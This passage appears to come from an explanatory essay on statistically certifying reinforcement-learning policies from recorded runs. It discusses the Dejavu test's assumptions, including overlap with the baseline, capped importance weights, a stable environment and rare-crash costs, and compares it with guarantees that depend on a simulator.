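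Dejavu reduces each run to one number before it bets, so a test that uses more of the information in each run might also need less data. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) examines whether such a test could do fundamentally better. It defines a measure of how much the recorded data differ from data that could arise if the new policy were no improvement. The smaller that difference, the more runs a test needs to tell the two apart.

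### What the guarantee needs

The baseline must sometimes take the actions the candidate would take. If it never uses the shortcut, its recordings contain no information about what happens there, and computing the weight would require dividing by zero. *Policy Certificates* (2018) points out that many efficient learning algorithms deploy deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. To use Dejavu, engineers must therefore run a baseline that varies its actions at random and accept the risk of those variations.

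The two policies also have to stay similar over a whole run. Dejavu's training penalizes KL divergence from the baseline. At a divergence of 0.001 per step, the logarithm of the weight varies by about 0.045 each step. Over 1,000 independent steps, this variation grows to about 1.4, above the value of 1 at which the cap takes effect. A large change in behaviour therefore has to come as a series of small promotions.

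The cap took effect in the experiments. The average weight would be exactly 1 without it, but was 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake. If the average was 0.80 at every step, the test could in the worst case have missed a cost of 20, four times the limit. The real error was probably much smaller, because that figure assumes the highest possible cost wherever the cap removed weight, and because the early steps, which count most, lose the least weight. Still, the proof does not strictly cover these runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls such methods "semi-safe", meaning that they would be safe if a reasonable but false assumption were true.

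The environment must also stay the same. The proof assumes independent runs that start in the same range of conditions and follow the same dynamics. If the delivery robot's baseline collected its recordings in summer, they provide little evidence about icy pavement in January. The "lifetime" guarantee covers any number of updates, but not changes in the machine or its surroundings. Tangri and Calliess leave such changes to future work, along with systems that run continuously without restarting.

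A limit on average cost is also hard to certify when the cost comes from rare crashes. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the engineers tolerate one crash in 100,000 runs. At α = 5%, the test needs about 600,000 recorded runs without a crash, even for a candidate identical to the baseline. If they tolerate no crashes, the limit is zero, and no amount of data lets any candidate pass. Dejavu therefore cannot give the strict guarantee required of a cautious simulator.

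### Guarantees that depend on the simulator

Other recent theory keeps the simulator inside the guarantee. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a vector $z$, which a program has to estimate for the real system. Its bound on the expected cost is

$$d+L_c\,\epsilon(N_{\text{real}}),$$

where $d$ is the budget, $L_c$ is the most that the cost can change per unit change in $z$, and $\epsilon$ is the expected error of the estimate with $N_{\text{real}}$ real samples. With a budget of 5, $L_c=10$ and an error of 0.1, the cost could reach 6. The proof assumes that training has made the policy meet the budget in every environment it covers, and that the real one is among them. These two assumptions already imply that the policy is safe when the program knows the real environment exactly, so the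 bound only adds the price of a wrong estimate. If the real robot has a fault that no training environment contains, the bound doesn't apply, whereas Dejavu's test would still be valid.

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), Ni and Kamgarpour use experience from a range of training tasks to learn a new real task faster, and aim to violate no constraints while learning it. They prove that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy and calculate how much interaction this takes. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm could do much better on the same problem. They tested the algorithm on navigation in small grids, and leave to future work the case where the real task comes from a different distribution from the training tasks.

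These stronger assumptions allow more exploration, because an algorithm that knows something about the possible environments can try actions whose results nobody has recorded on the real machine. SOOPER does this too, using the fallback policy that Wendl and colleagues require. Dejavu explores only within the baseline's random variations.

### Does this make physical knowledge unnecessary?

Dejavu's proof contains no masses, forces or equations of motion, so it is a counterexample to the broadest version of Pecka and colleagues' argument for a physics simulator. Dejavu also doesn't need the maximum slope that LoSBO requires. It can do without these assumptions because it never predicts the result of an action that the baseline has not tried.

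Certifying a policy from operating data requires known action probabilities, a bounded cost, enough overlap between the policy that collected the data and the one being certified, and an environment that stays the same. Engineers can read the probabilities from the code and check the overlap from the average importance weight. They cannot tell from the recordings whether the environment will stay the same, because that depends on the physical world. An engineer who knows that tyres wear out or that ice forms in January has a reason to doubt the guarantee before any change appears in the data.

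Dejavu also needs a safe initial policy, which its own test cannot supply. That policy must either be safe by design or pass a test on its own real runs, which take place before it is certified. Tangri and Calliess tested their initial policies this way, with 256 runs each on HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal. To make those runs likely to be safe, they trained the policies in simulation with much stricter limits, 0.5 instead of 5 and 1 instead of 8. They chose these limits by testing the policies at the most adverse combination of parameters in the "real" system's range, which is the worst-case method of a cautious simulator.
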